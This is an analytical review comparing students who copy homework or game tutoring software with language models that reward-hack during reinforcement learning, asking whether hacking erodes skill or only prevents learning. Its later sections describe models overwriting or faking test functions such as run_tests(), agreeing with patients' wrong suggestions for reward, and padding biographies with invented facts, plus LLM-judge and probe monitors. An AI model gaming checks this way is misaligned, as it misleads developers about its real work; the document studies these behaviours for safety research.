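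Chen (2022), in *Measuring the level of homework answer copying during COVID-19 induced remote instruction*, criticised earlier timing studies for having no record of how long honest students take, so they couldn't easily distinguish copying from guessing. Chen also objected that many applied one cutoff, such as 30 seconds, to every problem, although a one-step conceptual question takes far less time than a long calculation. Chen studied an online physics course of 209 to 250 students at the University of Central Florida and set a separate cutoff for each of 26 problems. The baseline was up to 42 students who said they had done all or most of the homework themselves.

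If the rest of the class had been copying, they should have made more very short attempts and got more of them right. Chen found a significantly higher share of short first attempts on only 2 of the 26 problems, and chance alone would produce one or two such results at the usual 5% threshold. Their short attempts were not significantly more often correct on any problem. The two groups' quiz, exam and course scores didn't differ significantly either.

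Chen's result is better evidence of how widespread fast copying was in that course than of how copying affects learning. It also depends on students telling the truth, and some problems had so few short attempts that even a 40-percentage-point difference in correctness wasn't statistically significant. But it is a reason not to assume that every fast answer was copied, particularly when the questions are multiple-choice, as Chen's were. The MIT problems often required several typed answers, which are much harder to guess.

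*A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) estimates copying without timing data. It infers each student's ability and tendency to copy from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a version of the model that leaves out guessing, students copied about 12% of their first attempts on average, and the rate didn't appear to depend on ability. Both results are close to MIT's. Among weaker students, though, most correct first attempts seemed to come from copying. Once the model accounted for copying, its estimates of ability from homework predicted ability on exams better. In reinforcement learning terms, removing the part of the proxy reward that came from the exploit brought it closer to the true reward.

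Detection errors probably make the MIT gap look smaller than it is, because they put some honest students among the copiers and some careful copiers among the honest students, which makes the two groups more alike. Errors that mostly catch struggling students, for example by mistaking their hurried guesses for copying, would instead exaggerate the gap.

### Right on the homework, wrong on the exam

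Psychologists at Rutgers University used a method that didn't require identifying which students copied. Over eleven years, they followed 2,433 students in 12 college lecture courses and compared each student's answers to online homework questions with the same student's answers to exam questions on the same fact or principle. If homework helps, a student should do at least as well on the later exam question. The researchers took doing better on the homework than on the exam to mean that a student hadn't benefited from answering the homework correctly. The share of such students rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017.

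In the last two years of the study, the researchers also asked students how they did their homework. Those who benefited said they came up with their own answers, and those who said they copied answers from another source did not benefit.

This sample is much larger than MIT's, and because the paired questions cover the same material, a student who is simply weak in the subject should do badly on both. But the measure depends on the gap between the two scores, and copying can change that gap by raising the homework score alone. If a student who used to get 60% on homework and 70% on exams starts copying and gets 95% on homework, but still gets 70% on exams, that student is no longer counted as benefiting from homework, despite knowing no less. The rise from 14% to 55% is therefore good evidence that homework scores became a worse measure of what students knew, but it doesn't show whether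 their knowledge fell, or by how much.

A poor return on homework does not always point to copying, either. *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* reports that physics students of lower aptitude got a negative benefit from completing homework. The researchers suspected copying, so they removed everyone who had completed more than 90% of the homework, on the theory that some of these students were getting their answers elsewhere. The relationship remained. They also found no link between exam scores and the average time students spent on each problem. These are rough checks, since a student can copy 70% of the homework and skip the rest. Still, the students' own reports in the Rutgers study cover only two of its eleven years, so copying may not explain the whole trend.

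### Gaming a tutoring program

The closest classroom parallel to a faulty verifier comes from tutoring software. A "cognitive tutor" breaks problems into steps, checks each answer and offers increasingly specific hints, the last of which gives the answer. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) studied "gaming the system", which means getting through the software by exploiting its feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. A student might type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number, or click rapidly through the hints. The paper distinguishes this from cheating because it uses loopholes without breaking any rule. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10 to 40% of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system.

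Baker and colleagues studied 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, who used software for two class periods to learn to draw scatterplots and took a test before and after. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of the eye, and recorded what they were doing. Pupils spent only 3% of the time gaming the software, but the frequency of gaming correlated with the final test score at −0.38, and at −0.34 after the researchers controlled for the first test score and general achievement. Off-task chatting took up 11% of the time and correlated more weakly with the final score, at −0.19, which wasn't statistically significant.

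| | Pupils | First test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, and low on the first test | 24 | 7% | 68% |

Unlike the MIT exam results, these scores separate erosion from forgone learning. The pupils who gamed the most improved by 36 points, so there was no erosion. They finished 24 points below pupils who had started just as low but weren't seen gaming, and that gap is the forgone learning. They finished 34 points below all 53 non-gamers on average, but part of that difference is due to prior knowledge.

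With only eight frequent gamers, the difference between 44% and 68% is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). Each pupil was observed about eight times, so one or two sightings were enough to make someone a frequent gamer. Random errors from so few observations would tend to weaken a real correlation, however, and the correlation across all 70 pupils is fairly secure. According to Baker's later retrospective, *Gaming the System*, the researchers had set out to study off-task behaviour in general, so they had not designed the study to find this result.

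Lost time can't be the explanation, because the frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as the non-gamers did (15% against 14%). One of two other explanations Baker and colleagues suggested is that pupils game on exactly the steps they find hardest. A pupil who games a difficult step gets past it without learning how to do it, while one who stops to chat to a neighbour still has to come back to it. GRPO likewise gives exploits the most weight on the hardest problems.

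The other suggestion is that gaming is a symptom of caring about finishing and not about learning. Pupils with this attitude may learn less from the software even when they aren't gaming it. One hint of this is that frequent gamers also talked to the teacher and classmates about the material more often, perhaps to collect answers there too. Baker and colleagues warned that if this explanation is right, a redesign that stopped the gaming might have no effect on learning. The final test would also be harder to interpret. A pupil who only wants to finish may not try hard on a test that counts for little, so some of the 24 points could reflect low effort masking what pupils had learned.

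### Learning from a revealed answer

Clicking straight to the last hint can be useful. A student who is stuck may want a worked example (a solved problem to study), and in many tutoring programs the last hint is the only worked example available. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) searched the logs of 39 geometry students for those who used hints this way.

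The researchers couldn't observe thinking directly, so they estimated it from pauses. The first part of the estimate is the time between seeing the revealed answer and entering it, minus about a second for typing. The second part, which covers reflection afterwards, is the extra time the student takes on the next step, compared with steps that follow an answer the student found without the last hint. They used each student's median to keep long interruptions from distorting the result.

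Among 18 students using the ordinary software, those who spent longer thinking about revealed answers tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation was 0.41 in a second group of 19, whose software also asked them to justify their answers. Thinking time barely correlated with scores on the first test, so these weren't simply the students who already knew more geometry. Total time spent on the software predicted improvement much less well, with a correlation of 0.23 in the first group.

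With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 0.8. Conscientious students may also both pause longer and learn more for other reasons. Shih and colleagues partly address this objection. Among 15 students with enough data, those whose thinking time increased as they went along also tended to improve more, although this was only marginally significant. Every student could see the answers, so the study can't show whether studying a revealed answer teaches as much as working it out. Later research on hints that reveal the answer has given mixed results.

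The finding suggests that students can learn from an answer they got by a shortcut, depending on what they do with it. But a copied formula or a final hint contains at least part of a solution, and many of the exploits that models find do not. For example, a response that replaces `run_tests()` with `pass` contains no worked example to learn from.

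## Students given answers: what experiments show

The MIT students chose whether to copy their homework. Several research groups have now run experiments in which they randomly assign some students an AI assistant that will usually solve a practice problem when asked. These students have a loophole, because they can get a good practice score without solving anything. The researchers then close the loophole by testing everyone without the assistant. Students who never had the assistant correspond to the clean-trained control.

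### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 in mathematics classes. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Marks for the practice problems and the exam both counted towards the final grade, so students had a reason to try on the exam.

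The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms. The control classes practised with their books and notes. "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" classes had the same model with a longer prompt that contained the correct solution and common mistakes supplied by teachers, along with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

The marks come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. For the two GPT arms, the table shows the control average plus the estimated effect of access, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

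| | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Plain access to GPT-4 raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice marks and had no detectable effect on exam marks.

GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Its errors clearly lowered practice marks, but the researchers found no evidence that they lowered marks on the matching exam problems, as they should have if students had studied the faulty reasoning. Arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, also lowered practice marks about as much as errors of logic did. Both results suggest that students copied the answers without reading them closely. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base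 both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them, and the analysis of errors makes withholding the more likely reason that GPT Tutor's students got better exam marks.

Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less.

### The gap between practice and test

Many of these studies report a gap between assisted practice and unaided performance, but the size of that gap is not a reliable measure of harm to learning. In the Turkish trial, the GPT Base students scored 15 points higher in practice than on the exam. The GPT Tutor students scored 33 points higher in practice, yet they did as well on the exam as the control group.

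The gap between students' practice scores with help and their later unaided scores mostly shows how much the help inflated the practice scores. The effect on learning is measured by comparing unaided scores between groups. Students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 5 points lower than the control group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored almost the same as the control group. Similarly, a wide gap between a model's proxy reward and true reward doesn't show how much learning the model missed.

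*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a university course on mathematical proof. The 75 students with early access to an AI chatbot and homework feedback scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the 78 students who got access later. On a midterm without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher homework scores did not reflect any detectable extra learning, but the students with early access don't seem to have learned much less either.

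*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that players of a game who did better with AI help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the help was harmful. On average, players with access to the AI did not do reliably better or worse in the unaided rounds than those without it.

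### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill closer to the one in the LeetCode runs. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

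The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), a difference of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, which is a difference of 17 percentage points, but either difference is large. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

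The AI group also ran into fewer errors, with a median of one against three in the control group. Some of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, which the quiz covered, and participants had to work out what they had got wrong before they could continue. The difference in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. We would expect this if people learn less about the steps they skip, since both groups had read code but the AI group had done much less debugging. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this analysis in advance, and each group had only 26 people, so the evidence is weak.

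They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
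| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

The first and last groups got their code in nearly the same way, but the last group then studied it. This fits the finding that geometry students learned more from revealed answers when they spent longer thinking about them. Two people are too few to establish anything, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have chosen the better methods.

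Nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores were about the same, so retyping a correct solution seems to have taught them no more than pasting it.

### Trials that found gains

Access to an AI assistant doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in randomly chosen sessions and banned it in the rest. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right and the group allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, the control group got 50.0% and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was marginally significant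 (p = 0.07).

Some of the first gain may come from cheating on the test itself. Students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain a week later is more trustworthy in that respect.

Using the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of users as working with the AI, for example by asking for explanations, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The 9% who had the AI do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. When they wrote another essay without AI a week later, that advantage was gone (−0.14 standard deviations). We would expect this pattern if the shortcut replaced practice, but the group included only about six students.

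The experiment also fixed the time available, so students who saved time on writing had little else to do with it, and on average they spent some of it reading and searching. At home they might have stopped working instead. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well on the exam.

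They also pooled 14 other randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The pool includes the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, so the average gain doesn't contradict it. The trials tested access to AI, which is often quite different from access to answers. In one trial of 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, some classes used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons, while the others continued with standard teaching. The pool excludes trials of working professionals and general online participants, so it doesn't include Shen and Tamkin's trial.

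A better way to study shortcuts is to give people the same tool and steer them towards different ways of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned learners in this way, including the Turkish one. In four, steering learners away from simply getting answers raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a fifth, a specially designed programming tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores. There is therefore fairly good evidence that how students use help matters, and it doesn't come only from students who chose for themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same distinction between trials and treats the comparisons by type of user in Shen and Tamkin's study and in Contractor and Reyes's as after-the-fact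 contrasts.

### Did students lose skill or fail to gain it?

The AI group learned less than the control group. Shen and Tamkin call this an "erosion" of skills, but it is forgone learning rather than erosion in the sense used here, because none of the participants had used Trio before and so they had almost no skill with it to lose.

The Turkish result is probably forgone learning too, though the evidence is less direct. The exam covered topics that teachers had already taught, so students had some skill beforehand, but the researchers didn't test it at the start of each session. A GPT Base student might have risen from 20% to 27% or fallen from 30% to 27%. A fall would mean that an hour or so of copying damaged what students already knew, and there is no obvious way it could.

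Students at Middlebury got about 30% right on a starting test. Even the few who had the AI do their work scored only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the control group a week later, which puts them at roughly 45%. The two tests had different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that the students' skills eroded.

The best evidence for erosion comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

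The last column below is calculated from the published averages by dividing the success rate by the share of problems that participants did not skip. Each cell gives the AI group first and the control group second.

| | Solved unaided | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
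| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The first experiment overstates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but left them in the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. The second experiment instead based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI, and the difference in success rates between the groups was 6 percentage points, down from 17.

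In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Their success rate was 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, while the control group's was 1 point higher. This drop seems to fit the definition of erosion, but adults are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour, and there is some evidence that they had partly stopped trying. Those who took answers skipped 13% of the final problems, against 7% in the control group. In the table, leaving out skipped problems removes 30% to 45% of the difference in each experiment, and that part may be masking. The true share could be larger, because careless attempts count as trying, or smaller, if people mainly skipped problems they couldn't do.

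Liu and colleagues warn that differences between types of user may not be causal, and one of their results shows why. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant had much the same experience as the control group, but they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. They were presumably more able or more motivated to begin with, though the short pretest hadn't detected this. As a rough correction, suppose the assistant harmed only those who took answers. The 6-point difference between the randomised groups then has to come from that 61% of participants, an average of about 10 points each. This is close to the 12-point difference found by comparing them directly with the control group, so selection probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

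Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because people took the tests immediately after losing access to the assistant. If they had only got used to quick answers, their performance might recover after a few problems, but people who had never learned Trio would still not know it the next day.

### When the rules of homework change

Outside experiments, researchers can compare students before and after a change that the students didn't choose. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) does this for a commercial mathematics platform, over nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that are easier or harder to hand over to AI, and supervised with unsupervised work, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. The study covers millions of interactions and a much longer period than any of the trials, but its conclusion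 depends on the assumption that no other change affected the problems AI could easily answer differently from the rest.

Teachers can also change homework so that students gain less by copying. Under dual submission, students hand in their answers, receive feedback or solutions, and then hand in corrections or reflections. A student who copied the first time should find it hard to explain what went wrong. In *Reflective Homework as a Learning Tool*, Dixit, Joshi and colleagues (2025) looked at 13 years of exams from a North Carolina State University computer architecture course that adopted dual submission in 2023. They compared scores on 29 exam questions used under both systems. Students scored significantly higher under dual submission on 8 questions and under single submission on 5, and the researchers concluded that the evidence strongly supports dual submission.

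Their own figures give less support than that. Across all 29 questions, significant or not, the average score was higher under dual submission on 14 and lower on 15. The mean difference is 0.29 points out of 20 in favour of dual submission, but this depends on one question, on which the average rose from 8.6 to 18.6 among only 13 students. Without that question, the mean difference slightly favours single submission. Chance would produce one or two significant results among 29 questions. There were 13, some favouring each method, which suggests that the classes or exams differed in other ways.

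The result is also hard to interpret because dual submission began just after ChatGPT's release. If students in those years copied more of their first submissions, that could have hidden a real benefit. The study didn't measure copying, so it is weak evidence either way about whether closing a loophole restores learning.

### Predictions for trained models

If reward hacking works like being given answers, three things should be true of a model trained with a loophole.

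First, the loss should be confined to the skills the model skipped practicing. Suppose a model trains on LeetCode problems and can overwrite the tests only on graph problems. Once the loophole is closed, it should do worse on graph problems than a control model trained without the loophole, but keep up on sorting and strings. It might still do fairly well on graph problems, because programming problems share many skills. If it fell behind on everything, the exploit would have to be doing harm in some way other than replacing practice.

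Second, hacking should prevent more learning than it erodes. When tested with the loophole closed, the model should end at or above its starting score but below the control's, and the gap with the control should be wider when hacking begins earlier. A score below the starting level, even after researchers got the model to attempt the problems honestly, would count against this prediction.

Third, the loss of learning should depend on whether the exploit still exposes the model to the method for solving the problem. Writing a fake run_tests() that contains only "pass" requires no work on the problem, but hard-coding the answers to a few real tests may require the model to work those answers out first. If the human results carry over, a model that hard-codes answers should lose less learning than one that fakes run_tests(), even when both hack equally often.

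### Two differences between students and models

The second prediction is the least secure of the three, because hacking could erode a model's skill in a way that copying doesn't erode a student's. Copying leaves a student's knowledge of algebra much as it was, apart from the missed practice. But every rewarded exploit changes the model's weights, possibly including ones it also uses to solve problems. Another difference is that students copy to save effort, while a model in the LeetCode runs saves no effort by hacking, since the reward did not penalise long solutions.

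A student can also study a copied answer. The two programmers who asked questions about code they hadn't written could learn from it after finishing the task. GRPO has no such step, so any thinking about an answer has to happen within the rollout, and the model gets the same reward whether it works out why the answer is right or only copies it. A model that finds the answer in its prompt may therefore learn mainly to look for answers in prompts. Even when an exploit reveals a full solution, the model could learn less from it than an attentive student would.

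## Models trained with and without a loophole

Language models allow a closer comparison than students do, because researchers can start two training runs from the same weights and leave a loophole in only one. Several groups have done this, but most were studying how to detect or prevent hacking, so they often left out one of the scores needed to distinguish erosion, forgone learning and masking.

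### Qwen3-4B on LeetCode

Two rounds of experiments have used the environment in which a response can define its own run_tests(). *Steering RL Training* reports the first, which consisted of three runs of 200 steps on 992 problems, with another 113 problems kept for testing. For the second, Wong and colleagues did ten runs of 400 steps. Each step covered 16 problems, so each run made about six and a half passes through the training problems. The model wrote its code without reasoning first.

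Every run with the loophole and no countermeasure ended in hacking. In the first round this took about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems with the loophole open, the trained models then exploited it in 79% of responses. In a further 14% they solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests as well. The clean-trained control hacked about 0% of the time. (The evaluation function had other names in these tests, such as verify_answer, so the models had learned more than to write "run_tests".)

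Before training, the model solved about 12% of the test problems. The hacked models still solved 14%, even though they had no need to, and some of the remaining 7% of responses may also have been correct. A low true reward with the loophole open is a poor measure of skill, but the 14% is a minimum for what the models could solve. Large erosion is therefore unlikely on average over the three runs, though the average may not hold for each run, because correct answers became rarer towards the end of some.

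To test the models with the loophole closed, the researchers used prompts that don't mention an evaluation function. This is better than silently disabling the exploit because these prompts are less likely to trigger the habit of writing fake tests.

In the second round, the untrained model again scored about 12%, and the clean-trained control finished far higher. Some of the other runs used an AI judge to penalise suspected hacking. The model still hacked in most of them, and they averaged 12.7% with the loophole closed. Runs with a more capable judge had less hacking and averaged 19.4%. Other runs replaced the judge with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model hacked in most of these too, and they ended slightly below the untrained model. Wong and colleagues also report that performance fell in runs without a monitor when the model discovered the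 exploit.

After 400 steps of training on LeetCode problems, models that mostly hacked were about as good at them as when they started. The 6.7-point difference between the two judges' runs is a rough estimate of this forgone learning. The estimate is confounded because the judges sometimes penalised honest solutions by mistake, which can also hold back learning.

The final scores don't show how the model's skill changed during training. It began with a success rate of about 20% on the training problems, which were easier for it than the test problems. Wong and colleagues put the average solve rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out, so the model had been learning. If its skill on the test problems grew in the same proportion, it would have reached about 21% before hacking took over, and then finished without most of that gain. This still counts as forgone learning, but the model may have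 learned some of the skill and then lost it or stopped using it. A test halfway through the run would have helped determine whether this happened.

Hacking may also have masked some of the models' skill rather than eroded it. The researchers didn't try to elicit more honest attempts from the hacked models, so the 12.7% could understate their ability. They also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Training all the weights might erode the skill more.

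The result may also depend on the loophole. The first round included one run with each of two alternative loopholes, in which the prompt contained an editable test function with ten of the test cases. Both appeared to drastically affect performance with the loophole closed, but a single run of each is weak evidence. A collapse in correctness also isn't always due to hacking. Of the 670 runs behind the second paper, 12 ended with the model producing mostly useless responses, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!". All 12 involved either a monitor or a reward for partly correct code, and one had no loophole.

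### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues built two more environments for the same model, and in one of them hacking did no detectable harm to the skill.

In that environment, the model answers patients' medical questions. Each question ends with a suggestion from the patient, which is right half the time. The model gets 1 point if its answer agrees with a physician's reference answer. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient gets half a point, so the model can exploit the reward by going along with the patient. The researchers measured skill on questions without any suggestion, which closes the loophole.

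The best probe-based monitor reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of the clean-trained control. Performance was 1.2 points lower than in the unmonitored runs, though it should have been higher if hacking had been holding back the model's medical skill. The best AI judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points and had no effect on performance. The monitored runs trained on easier questions, so the comparison could hide a small loss.

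The results probably differ from those on LeetCode because of the rewards. A correct medical answer earns twice as much reward as the exploit, so the model can always earn more by getting better at the task. On LeetCode, a model that already overwrites the tests earns no extra reward for solving the problem.

The other environment asks for one-paragraph biographies of famous people. An AI system extracts the factual claims and checks them against the start of the person's Wikipedia article. The clean-trained control's reward gave equal weight to detail (the number of claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that the article supports) and writing quality. The loophole was to count detail twice, and the model trained with it padded its biographies with invented dates, places and awards.

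The first three rows below are results from Wong and colleagues. Each is an average over ten runs, except the untrained model's, which needed only one evaluation. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the first three.

| | Before training | Clean-trained control | Trained with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
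| Claims per biography | 4.5 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Supported claims per biography | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The hacked model's correctness fell to half its starting level, but it made about three times as many claims as before, and the number of supported claims seems to have gone up. Correctness is the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with three true claims about someone and twelve false ones scores 0.20, however reliably the model can produce the three. The lower score does not by itself show that the skill eroded.

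The hacked model produced fewer supported claims than the control, even though it made far more claims overall. The control can't have learned many new facts about Nelson Mandela from this training, because the reward didn't supply the correct ones. It presumably learned to pick claims it was surer of. The hacked model may have failed to learn this, or may be able to do it but not be rewarded for it. No closed-loophole test can distinguish these possibilities, because the prompt is the same whether or not detail counts double. Asking the hacked model for only the facts it was certain of would have been an easy way to find out.

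### Two small models that rewrote their tests

Wu and Tang found the largest apparent loss of programming skill. Their main experiments used Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have about 4 and 3 billion parameters. They chose these models because both came out before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so any hacking should come from the new training. Training lasted 200 steps and used the same rewards as Wong and colleagues' runs, again on medium and hard LeetCode problems.

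They gave the models write access to the tests when measuring hacking, but not when measuring skill. Besides LeetCode, they used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of mostly simpler Python problems that the models weren't trained on. The "mitigated" rows are for models that were trained with the loophole but got a lower reward for rollouts whose internal activations resembled those associated with taking a shortcut.

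| | Hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, clean-trained | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi, loophole | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi, loophole, mitigated | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama, clean-trained | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama, loophole | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama, loophole, mitigated | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% | 41.8% |

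Phi's LeetCode score was 15.2% after clean training and 1.2% after training with the loophole. Wu and Tang argue that scores without write access "directly reflect legitimate solving ability". Those scores exclude fake passes, but exploits that the model writes out of habit can still affect them, and the habit is very strong in a model that rewrites the tests in 99.9% of its responses.

We can check how much of the loss masking could explain. Suppose that hacking did no harm to the skill at all. Every response is either an exploit with no real solution in it, or an honest attempt that succeeds as often as the clean-trained control does. The closed-loophole score would then be

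$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{hack rate}) \times \text{clean-trained score}.$$

For the hacked Llama model, the formula gives 0.211 × 6.8%, or 1.4%, and the model scored 1.9%. For the hacked Phi model, it gives almost zero, and the model scored 1.2%. The mitigated models also fit, with predictions of 11.4% for Phi (actual 12.0%) and 5.8% for Llama (actual 5.1%). Wu and Tang tried four mitigations on each model, which makes ten models trained with the loophole, including the two unmitigated ones. The formula's prediction is within 2.3 percentage points of the LeetCode score for all ten.

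This doesn't prove that the skill survived. Models that hacked more may also have learned less, which would produce a similar pattern, and a model may exploit the loophole only on the hardest problems. But the drop from 15.2% to 1.2% is about what masking alone would produce, so it is not good evidence that the skill itself was harmed.

The formula fails for two newer models. Qwen3-4B hacked 79.0% of the time after training with the loophole, about as often as Llama, but still solved 11.5% of the LeetCode problems without write access. Its mitigated version hacked 18.1% of the time and solved 20.1%. There was no clean-trained Qwen3 control, but applying the formula backwards to the mitigated version gives a clean score of about 25%. That predicts about 5% for the hacked model, roughly half its actual score. Many of its responses with rewritten tests must also have contained working solutions,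 like the 14% that *Steering RL Training* found for the same model. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, solving 14.0% after hacking and 24.5% with mitigation.

HumanEval and MBPP probably measure skill better, because their problems look different from the training problems and may not trigger the habit as strongly. The hacked models scored 2 to 11 points lower than the controls on these benchmarks. We can estimate the noise from the runs that used the mitigations without a loophole, where they should have made little difference. Phi's HumanEval score varied only between 65.2% and 68.2% in those runs, so its 57.3% after hacking looks like a real loss. Llama's MBPP score varied between 40.0% and 48.8%, so its 2-point loss could easily be chance.

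The 11-point deficit on HumanEval is much smaller than the LeetCode collapse would suggest, so Phi could clearly still program. The paper doesn't give Phi's score before training, so we can't tell whether the deficit reflects skill that Phi lost or skill that it never gained.

### A number game with an exact true reward

*Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game. The model gets several numbers and a target, and must combine all the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It returns two files, one with the problem and its expression and the other with the test function. It can edit both. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know the true reward throughout training.

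The study covered eight Qwen and Llama models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the game even though the loophole was available.

The researchers then tried finetuning models on about 15,600 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these responses were hacks, because the researchers kept every response that passed the tests. After this finetuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't hacked before, reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

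In the two models that hacked without finetuning, true reward levelled off as hacking began, while in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it fell. The paper concludes that hacking competes with genuine reasoning and displaces it, and calls the change unlearning.

The results clearly show that hacking displaced honest solutions from the model's output, but they don't show that the model unlearned how to play the game. The researchers measured true reward with the loophole open, and a response can't count as both a hack and a correct solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time in the final evaluation, so its true reward couldn't have been above 3.7%, whatever it was able to do. When the researchers removed the hacks from the finetuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model hardly hacked and its true reward reached about 78%, so it could learn the game. To show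 that the hacking model had unlearned it, the researchers would have needed to evaluate that model again with the test file read-only.

In one variant, the training prompt included a sentence describing the loophole, and the model hacked almost every time. Removing that sentence at test time nearly eliminated the hacking. This is a reason to suspect masking, because a model whose hacking depends on one sentence may well have kept other abilities that it wasn't using.

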